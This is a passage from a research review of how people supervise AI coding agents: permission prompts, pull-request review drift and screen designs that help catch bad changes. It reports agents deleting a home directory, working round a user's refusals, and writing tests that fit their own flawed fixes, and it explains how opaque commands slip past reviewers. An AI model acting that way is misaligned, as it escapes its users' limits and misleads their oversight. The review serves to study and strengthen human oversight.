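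Plans may contain more to object to than commands do. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings and bad approaches are the kinds of problems a plan reveals. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changing, a user who read both equally carefully would produce the rates Anthropic reports. To compare how carefully people read the two, researchers would have to plant faults in plans as well.

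Rejecting a plan may also achieve more than refusing a command, because it rejects the whole approach rather than blocking one action. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it continued another way. They couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had tried to set. A user who has noticed that refusing a command achieves less than rejecting a plan may see little point in refusing commands.

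Reviewing plans more carefully would not protect users from a bad command, because the agent chooses its commands later, as it works. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". A plan to remove a stray file would have looked reasonable, but in a terminal "~" stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that directory instead.

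### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people who review code carefully don't necessarily approve actions carefully. It covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this, compared with 67% of the rest.

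The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, but the sample can't show that they behave alike. Careful code reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 percentage points less likely to seven points more likely than the others to approve this way. The 61% figure is more informative because it means most careful code reviewers often let some actions through without a close look.

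Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long developers had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers who inspected the agent's code changes line by line were more careful with several types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that the displayed changes give people something concrete to check.

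Approving without close review is not always a mistake. A developer who has seen `npm test` run a hundred times loses little by approving it at a glance, and the survey recorded habits rather than errors. Wu and colleagues hypothesize, but do not test, that people review requests less closely as a session goes on. Anthropic's 17% and 5% figures support this, though they come from different testers. Whether anything similar happens over months of reviewing agents' code is a separate question.

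Developers' reports of their own attention may be unreliable. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 people about permission requests and let them choose several answers. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. Yet 70% said elsewhere that they paid close attention to permissions, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The testers were different people in a different setting, but their detection rate of 13.6% is hard to reconcile with about half of users reading requests carefully.

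Of the respondents, 77% said they checked requests more closely when these involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. That would be a sensible way to use limited attention if people can recognise those requests.

Some developers may supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it instead of reviewing each prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent still more freedom. Wu and colleagues cite the same research as showing that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. This kind of supervision may catch a wrong approach sooner than a series of prompts would, but it is little help against a single command that deletes a directory in a fraction of a second.

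### Prompts that don't reveal the effect

A user who reads a permission prompt carefully can still approve a harmful action, because the prompt shows the command but not what it will do. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 97 of them about Claude Code. They judged that the user's role in approving actions contributed to the misuse in 105 reports. Of those, 80 involved a user who had let actions run without approval, 31 involved an uninformative prompt, and some involved both.

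Some prompts are hard to read. When asked to replace one word in a file, Codex requested permission to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Other prompts are short but don't show what the command will do. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in `setup.py`. An ordinary build command can run code hidden in a dependency, and that code might copy the user's login keys.

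These counts don't measure how often prompts fail, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of commands that worked. Also, 83 of the 290 reports described a weakness without any demonstrated harm. The reports do include opaque commands, however, which Anthropic's experiment left out. Its testers saw clearly dangerous commands, so a person who read the prompt had a fair chance of recognising the danger. The detection rate for opaque commands could be lower still, even among people who read every word.

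Telling users to pay more attention to permission prompts has limited value. Someone who studies `python3 setup.py` for a minute learns no more than someone who glances at it. To learn more, they would have to open the script and work out what it does, which might take ten minutes, while the agent waits and choosing Yes takes one keystroke. Approval screens could shorten that check by showing which files a command would change.

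## Repeated review of AI agents' pull requests on GitHub

Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. People who review agents' pull requests have more time for each decision, but many do it for months and might also become less careful. GitHub keeps a public record of these reviews, so researchers can follow the same person over time. The records are close to the situation in this report because reviewers were deciding on AI-written changes to real projects. However, none of the studies recorded a confidence score on the changes, and the GitHub records don't show which changes were bad.

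### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin opened in fairly popular projects. Together, they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, mostly in the first half of 2025.

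The study has a within-reviewer design, which splits each person's reviews into an early and a late half and compares the two. Comparing all the reviews from January with all those from July could mislead, because more lenient people might have joined in the meantime. Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
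|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because GitHub lets reviewers comment without approving or requesting changes. A reviewer who comments, later requests changes and finally approves has approved in only one of three reviews, even though the pull request passed.

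The 14.5-point rise is the difference between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews. Between the early and late halves, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because every reviewer contributes to both halves. The paper doesn't make clear whether the latest tenth contains each reviewer's last reviews or only the reviews with the highest running numbers, which would all come from the busiest reviewers.

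Individual reviewers also varied a lot. In the later half of their reviews, 52% approved more often than in the earlier half, 28% less often and 20% equally often. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so one extra approval changes the rate for one half by about 12 points. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything.

### The comparison with human-written pull requests

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everybody, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects; 728 people appeared in both sets of reviews. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' pull requests and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for agents' work was about ten percentage points higher than for human work, partly because the rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%.

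This is good evidence against general leniency, but it compares calendar months rather than the same reviewers over time. Only 26 people had enough agent reviews in both periods for a paired test. Both trends could also arise if developers handed more routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones. Approval would then rise for agents' pull requests and fall for people's without any reviewer changing their standards. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of agents' pull requests stayed the same, but size is a poor guide to difficulty, as the two-line empty-basket patch shows.

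They also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer. Approval rose with the number of past reviews for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%, so they concluded that experience was responsible. But a person's review count and the date always rise together, and 17 reviews are rarely enough to tell the two effects apart.

### Habituation, workload or better agents

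Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the extra approvals. Reviewers may have become habituated, checking less after many uneventful approvals. They may have had too much to review and approved changes to clear the backlog. Or the agents may have improved and earned more trust. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, but acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

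Without that measure, the approval rate cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose half of the agents' changes are good, and reviewers approve 50% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The approval rate is then 30%. If the share of good changes rises to two-thirds and reviewers behave as before, the approval rate rises to 37%. It also rises to 37% if the share stays at half but reviewers approve 57% of the good changes and 17% of the bad ones.

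The main argument for habituation is the fall in comments. Yu and colleagues reason that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect as deeply as before. However, comments are an indirect measure of inspection. They count the problems that a reviewer found and thought worth writing down, so better code would also bring fewer of them. Justified trust can reduce inspection too, since checking is less useful when fewer changes are bad.

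The fall in comments may also largely result from the rise in approvals, because a reviewer who requests changes has to say what is wrong, while one who approves can stay silent. For example, if approvals averaged 0.4 comments in the early period, other reviews must have averaged about 1.25 to give the overall average of 1.01. If both of those averages stayed the same, the rise in approvals alone would lower the overall average to 0.89, which accounts for more than half of the observed fall. If approvals had no comments at all, the rise would account for nearly all of it. Yu and colleagues don't report comments separately for approvals and other reviews. They also found that comments fell most among the people whose approvals rose most (a correlation of −0.56), but this could have the same explanation.

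Reviewers may also have learned that commenting on an agent's code takes more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that 47.6% of the conversations people started about human-written code led to a related change without further exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. Roughly two-thirds of the conversations about agent-written code continued with the agent, and some led to a change later. In one of them, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't.

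The review delays are also inconclusive. The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. This fits a growing backlog and makes it unlikely that reviewers were approving pull requests as soon as they appeared. But the delay includes the time before the reviewer opened the page, so it doesn't show whether they spent ten seconds or an hour reading. Reviews that came after a longer delay were also not significantly more likely to be approvals, so there is little support for the idea that a backlog pushes people to approve.

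Follow-up reviews could produce all three trends. When a reviewer returns to a pull request after the agent has corrected it, more time has passed since it opened, there is less left to criticise, and approval is more likely. A person's earliest reviews in the data are mostly first looks at a pull request, while their later ones may include more follow-ups. Yu and colleagues do not say that they separated first looks from follow-ups.

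Reviewers may also have become choosier about what they review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that practitioners may defer or turn away an AI-written pull request if it is too broad, is poorly explained or has no responsible owner. Reviewers who learn to skip such pull requests will approve a larger share of those they review, even if their standards don't fall. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), pull requests reviewed only by people had a merge rate of 68.4%, compared with 45.2% for those reviewed only by AI tools. This difference may be partly because people choose to review changes they already expect to merge.

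Yu and colleagues also found that, among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by nine or ten points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. They interpreted this as a change in the reviewers rather than in any one agent. But all the main agents received updates during 2025, and general improvement in the agents would produce much the same pattern. Across all 400 reviewers, only the rise for Copilot was statistically clear.

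A better test would give fresh reviewers a random mix of early and late pull requests with the dates hidden. If they approved the late ones no more often, improving code could not explain the trend. Researchers would also need to know how many bad changes were approved, because reviewers' trust can grow more than the improvement in the code justifies. If the share of bad changes falls from 20% to 10% while the detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, reviewers still approve eight bad changes for every 100 proposed.

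### How many agent pull requests a person reviews

The 400 reviewers regularly review agents' work, but many agent pull requests have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.6% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 15.9% had a person take part in the review.

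These figures probably understate human review, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed. Somebody who read the change carefully and merged it without commenting would not be counted as a reviewer. The unreviewed group also includes pull requests that nobody merged, where a missing review does no harm to the code.

The low share reflects where people use agents more than how reviewers treat agents' pull requests. In projects where the data include pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. In the other projects, the share for agents works out at about 10%. Comments did differ in the projects with both, where about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on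 people's.

A visible human comment may not reflect much checking either. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, by human and AI authors, in 207 projects. Once these projects had adopted AI agents as reviewers, the agents took part in 36%, 76% or 93% of reviews on average, depending on how the project had introduced AI. In 75–95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents did the inspection and a person then added one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the fix.

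In two of the three groups of projects, these agent-led reviews were faster than human-only ones. Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in quality, but they measured quality by warning signs in the review process, not by faults in the code. The sign that increased most was the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which happens almost automatically when a project sends every pull request to one AI reviewer.

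Human review of agents' pull requests has become more common. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share was about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

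The fall in unreviewed merges and Yu and colleagues' findings can both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as opposites. More projects may require human review while each reviewer looks less closely. The study periods also overlap only slightly, since Yu's data mostly end when the fall begins.

Agarwal and colleagues show that independent review can look more or less common for agents' code than for human-written code, depending only on whether the agent is considered the author or a tool. In an average project, the author was the only person in the discussion of 40.1% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. For the agents' pull requests, this person was usually the developer who had set the agent to work. That developer counts as an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is approving their own work if the agent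 is considered a tool.

The mix of agents can also shift the totals. The 2026 study *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found visible human involvement, meaning feedback that led to changes or a reviewer's own edits, in 15.4%. This included 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex users may do more of their checking before they open the pull request, which these records can't show.

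### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter with AI than these records suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, an October 2026 survey, 239 practitioners in 31 countries answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

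| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Some records of behaviour fit these answers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared fixes for slow code in projects that received them from both agents and people. Of the closed fixes, 24% of agents' and 41% of people's had approval from someone other than the author. About 95% of the approved fixes from each group were merged. In the crewAI project, the same code deletion stalled when submitted from an agent's account but was merged when submitted from a person's. In Yu's figures, agents also received less approval than people in January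 2025, but more by June.

The survey's design may explain part of the gap. Respondents saw both versions of each question together, which encourages them to contrast the two, and caution about AI sounds more professional. Each participant in Singh and colleagues' experiment saw only one label, and an AI label had no statistically supported effect on what people accepted. The survey also came more than a year after most of Yu's data, so reviewers may have become stricter.

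The question about doubt was also limited to what reviewers do when they cannot verify part of a change in the time available, so it applies only if they have noticed something to verify. A reviewer of the empty-basket patch who never thinks of the checkout has no doubt to resolve, and could truthfully say they block doubtful AI changes while still approving this one. The harm from habituation would occur before that point, because reviewers would be less likely to have doubts at all.

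The survey provides little evidence of habituation itself. People who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests reported a slightly smaller trust gap, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and a second test found no significant difference between experience groups. The researchers recruited some respondents from projects in AIDev, so the survey and Yu's study may share participants. With consent from any shared participants, researchers could compare their survey answers with their actual reviews.

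"Manual review" can also mean very different amounts of checking. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, paid for the survey. In it, 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging, but 58% said they understood the code's intent without every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

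### Maintainers who were careful

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what happens when experienced reviewers take their time. It recruited four maintainers of three well-known Python projects and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The maintainers judged 296 AI-written patches for real issues in those projects, taken from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. In the main analysis, every AI patch had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

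The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and roughly half that share of the AI ones. They rejected AI patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. They turned down many patches even though they had been told that the patches passed automated tests, which is similar to seeing a reassuring label. Careful reviewers can evidently see differences that tests miss. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because the maintainers may have recognised an old patch or guessed from the style that an AI had written one.

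The 68% also shows that a rejection doesn't prove a fault, since these maintainers turned down about a third of the patches their own projects had once merged. Most of the rejected patches were close to mergeable, because the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. The maintainers could only accept a patch or request changes, which often means a small correction and another review, so a rejected patch may still fix the bug if the objection was to its style.

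METR adjusts for this strictness by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, the rate for human patches, and concludes that about half of the test-passing AI patches would not be merged. Because there were only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the share of mergeable AI patches between about 42% and 62%. The adjustment also corrects only for good patches that maintainers rejected, so it still counts bad patches they accepted as mergeable. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, an overall acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only about 29% of the AI patches were good.

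The maintainers reviewed patches in several rounds, so METR could check whether they became more lenient. It found no sign of this, but the estimate is imprecise, and acceptance could have risen by as much as nine percentage points per round or fallen by nearly six. The conditions also differed from everyday review because the maintainers were paid for their time, their decisions didn't lead to real merges, and the AI patches couldn't be revised. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write patches that maintainers accept more often.

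METR's result makes the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found harder to interpret. If careful maintainers reject a third of good human patches, then reviewers who were new to agents and wary of them may have rejected many good changes too. Some of the later approvals could be for good changes that the same reviewers would have rejected earlier, but the records cannot show how many.

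## Interfaces that show evidence or ask for a judgement

METR's maintainers could check each patch carefully because METR paid for their time. A team that lacks the time for such careful checks, or an extra reviewer for risky changes, can redesign the approval screen instead. Some designs give the reviewer something to check, such as what the program does before and after the fix. Others make the reviewer think before seeing the machine's advice. Developers seem to have few ideas of their own for keeping reviews thorough. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of those surveyed worried that over-reliance on AI leads to shallower reviews. They offered helpful strategies for the other serious problems they reported, but none for this one.

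### Running the program before and after a patch

*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents iFix, a tool that runs the program with each proposed patch, so that people don't have to work out what it will do just by reading the patch. iFix runs the test that exposed the bug on the old code and with each patch. It identifies the variables that the faulty line affects and lists their values in a table, with one column for the old code and one for each patch. Colours mark the values that differ.

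One bug in the study came from a Java statistics library. The program multiplied two sample sizes and used the result in a calculation that grew too large for its number type. The value wrapped round to a negative number, and the program then tried to take its square root. A repair tool produced 33 patches that passed every test, but several had changed the formula and passed by accident. The iFix table shows the negative value beside the positive ones, which points to the cause and to the patch that changes only the number type.

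Wang and colleagues tested iFix with 28 programmers, 20 of them students. Each fixed three bugs, one with iFix, one with an older tool that narrows down the patches by asking questions, and one with a plain list of patches. They had up to 20 minutes per bug.

| | Plain list | Filtering questions | iFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct patch | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Average time | 11.8 min | 11.1 min | 7.5 min |
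| Felt confident in the patch | 7 of 28 | 10 of 28 | 21 of 28 |

Eight people failed with the plain list and nobody failed with iFix, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.008). iFix's lead of two people over the filtering tool could easily be chance, but iFix was significantly faster than both alternatives. People's confidence also matched their results more closely with iFix. With the plain list, 20 people were right but only seven felt confident.

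The runtime table probably explains much of the gain, since 27 of the 28 participants checked patches with iFix without opening a debugger. But iFix also groups similar patches and at first shows at most five, so the study cannot isolate the table's effect.

A larger limitation for approval gates is that the list always contained a correct patch. Participants had to pick it out and never had to reject every patch, whereas a reviewer at a gate usually sees one patch, which may be wrong. Extra confidence would do harm at a gate if the table made a wrong patch look convincing. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Eladawy and colleagues in which a plausible but wrong patch cut programmers' success rate by 65% compared with having no patch.

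The table also covers only the code that the failing test runs. For the empty-basket patch, it would show that the average price is now zero where the code used to crash, but it would show the closed checkout only if the test also ran the checkout code. Like the status displays in the icing experiments, the table describes what happens and leaves the decision to the person.

### A test that fails before the fix and passes after it

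Google has its repair agent write a test along with each fix. The test should fail on the old code, which shows that it reproduces the bug, and pass on the new code. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* that the engineers who review the agent's fixes strongly prefer to have such a test and feel more confident with one. They did not measure whether the test helps engineers reject bad fixes.

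The researchers measured how much the test reveals about the fix. The agent made 20 attempts at each of 120 real bugs, and a fix counted as plausible if it passed a test that the human developer had written and the agent had not seen.

| Patches considered | Share with a plausible fix |
|---|---|
| All patches | 18% |
| Patches that add or change any test | 24% |
| Patches with a test that fails on the old code and passes with the agent's fix | 44% |
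| Patches with a test that fails on the old code and passes with the human developer's fix | 77% |

A reviewer can't see the information in the last row, because nobody has written the human fix yet. The relevant figure is 44%, which means more than half of the fixes with a suitable test still failed the developer's test. One reason is that an agent can fit the fix to its own test. If it assumes an empty basket should have an average price of zero, it will write a fix that returns zero and a test that expects zero. The test will fail before the fix and pass after it, and the checkout will still close.

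The test is nevertheless useful evidence. It accompanied 41% of the plausible fixes, and the published rates imply that it accompanied about 11% of the others. Its presence therefore multiplies the odds that a fix is plausible by about 3.6. If the same rates held for a tool whose fixes are right 80% of the time, about 93% of fixes with such a test would be right, compared with about 73% of those without one. But a team that rejected every fix without such a test would also reject 59% of the good ones.

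A screen that shows only "12 tests passed" can hide whether any of those tests concern the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that agents ran in 643 attempts to repair 110 bugs, then reran the checks on the original code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence that the bug was fixed, because they also passed on the original code. Nearly all of those checks did show that the fix had not broken something else.

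Most agents also ran at least one check that exercised the bug, so the share of fixes without any relevant evidence was lower. In 23.8% of attempts by agents that received no feedback on their checks, every check the final patch passed would also have passed on the faulty code.

When Xu and Wu told agents the results of rerunning the checks on the old code, 13.6% of attempts ended without relevant evidence, compared with 21.4% for agents that got only a general reminder. The reruns took a median of 11 seconds per attempt. The share of bugs repaired hardly changed (66.8% against 66.0%). Better checks could still help a reviewer tell which fixes to trust, but nobody seems to have tested that.

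### The same facts arranged differently

Reviewers can have all the evidence in front of them and still fail to connect it to the decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions about whether an AI agent could take an action. Half of the requests were legitimate, and half would have broken a restriction the user had set.

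Each participant used one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also quoted the user's restriction and listed the agent's earlier steps in chronological order. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and briefly stated their combined effect above the buttons. It did not label any request as unsafe.

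| | Description | Exact action | Facts in time order | Same facts, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Sensitivity | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Criterion | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Median time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
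| Error in stated confidence (Brier score) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The sensitivity and criterion rows come from applying the earlier formulas to the group averages. People with more information were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and less inclined to approve requests in general.

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information, which is partly to be expected because the first two screens left out the restriction that the unsafe requests would break. The effect of arrangement alone is much less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked screen than with the time-ordered one, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For legitimate requests, the plausible range for the difference in approval rate is from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher.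 The evidence that the linked screen saved time is slightly firmer, with a plausible saving of 0.1 to 11 seconds.

The Brier scores overstate the improvement in people's confidence judgements, because a group that is right more often gets a better score even if its members cannot tell their good decisions from their bad ones. If everyone had given their group's true accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.217 for the plainest screen and 0.155 for the linked one. The actual scores were better by only 0.007 and 0.012.

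Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends partly on how many legitimate requests people refuse. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the plainest screen with the linked one adds 4.7 hours, or 17 seconds per request, and stops 0.31 more unsafe actions. The change is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than about 15 hours of damage. But people also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests, and if each refusal wastes ten minutes, the threshold rises to about 47 hours.

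People who see so few unsafe requests might also read less carefully than the volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe. Another weakness of the linked screen is that reviewers depend on its statement of the combined effect. Every statement in the experiment was correct, but in a separate test, the software that would supply these statements missed 13 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

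### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a decision so that the person has to think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

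In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these groups also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure, but the figure made no significant difference.

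| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but people using them still did much worse on these cases than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over simply making them wait.

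Overall accuracy did not improve, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. When the AI was right, participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing, as inferred from the averages. The loss per case was small, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the losses added up.

The same trade-off could matter more to a code-review team than the time spent waiting. Suppose forcing lowers the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points for bad fixes and five points for good ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 fixes, 50 of them bad, reviewers would stop eight more bad fixes, saving 320 hours, but would also reject about 48 more good ones, losing 190 hours. A 30-second wait on every fix would add only eight hours, so the team would save about 120 hours overall. If each bad merge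 took up 10 hours instead of 40, the team would lose about 120 hours.

People tend to dislike the designs that help them most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted and liked their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't, but this was clear only for the full task of choosing an ingredient to replace and its substitute. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to replace.

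A forcing question could also be about the content of the proposal, but the evidence on which question to ask is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group accepted faulty work less often than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from people who got no question. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the assumptions group had less than half the no-question group's odds of judging correctly. Participants found the what-if question more helpful.

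Nobody has established that forcing reviewers to complete an extra step works in code review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box. It adds that introducing a forced step while keeping an impossible deadline may leave reviewers less time to think about the most serious cases.

### Training people to judge their own confidence

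Reviewers who see a confidence score have to weigh it against their own confidence, which may be just as badly calibrated. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the calibration of people's own confidence on the income-prediction task. They first compared three methods on 241 people working without an AI. One group thought of reasons why their answer might be wrong, another bet coins on each answer, and the third made 20 practice predictions with feedback on their accuracy and confidence.

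All three groups made more accurate predictions than people without training, but only the groups that thought of opposing reasons or got feedback had better-calibrated confidence. Thinking of opposing reasons was more tiring. Feedback took extra time and needed cases with known answers, for which a software team could use old patches.

Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback method on 117 people working with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Training reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. It also improved final accuracy, though partly because trained participants made better predictions before seeing the AI's advice. They had practised on 20 cases with known answers, so they may have learned about incomes as well as about their own confidence.

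When they disagreed with the AI, trained participants went with whichever side was more confident more often than untrained people did. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right, or unsure and wrong. When the AI's confidence was misleading, trained participants made more errors than untrained people. Training reviewers this way could increase errors if the tool is overconfident. For example, a programmer who is 80% sure that an average price of zero closes the checkout might defer to the AI because its patch is labelled 95% confident.

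### Different support for different tasks

Support that helps with one task may not help with another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested several kinds of support on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law-school admission test. In both experiments, the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly, and 20 participants used each kind of support.

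| | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: AI errors corrected | Logic: accuracy | Logic: AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with its probabilities | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| AI's answer with its explanation | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, no kind of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone, although the difference in corrected errors was large and narrowly missed significance. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations clearly led to the highest accuracy, but participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

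One plausible reason is that people can check a written argument line by line, whereas an explanation of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture. In a third experiment, with 27 people, explanations of the puzzles made participants more confident but not more accurate. A patch explanation may help most if it makes claims that the reviewer can check against the code, such as where the program uses the average price. This is an inference, since none of the tasks involved code.

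### How a team can measure its own gate

Because results depend so much on the task, a team cannot assume that a new screen works for its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for assessing agents at banks, proposes judging an approval step by its records instead of its settings. If people approve by reflex, the agent would count as more autonomous than its configuration suggests. The proposed evidence includes approval times, rates of editing and rejection, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

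Planted errors give the most direct estimate of the detection rate. The team occasionally sends reviewers a harmless patch it knows is wrong and blocks it from merging. If reviewers catch 15 of 30, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, and if they catch 50 of 100, it is about 10. The planted errors should resemble real ones and include some in complex code, where reviewers miss more. They should also be rare, because too many might make reviewers unusually alert. For example, adding 100 planted patches to a set of 1,000 fixes that already contains 50 bad ones would nearly triple the share of bad fixes. A large organisation could also use planted patches to run the missing experiment on confidence labels.

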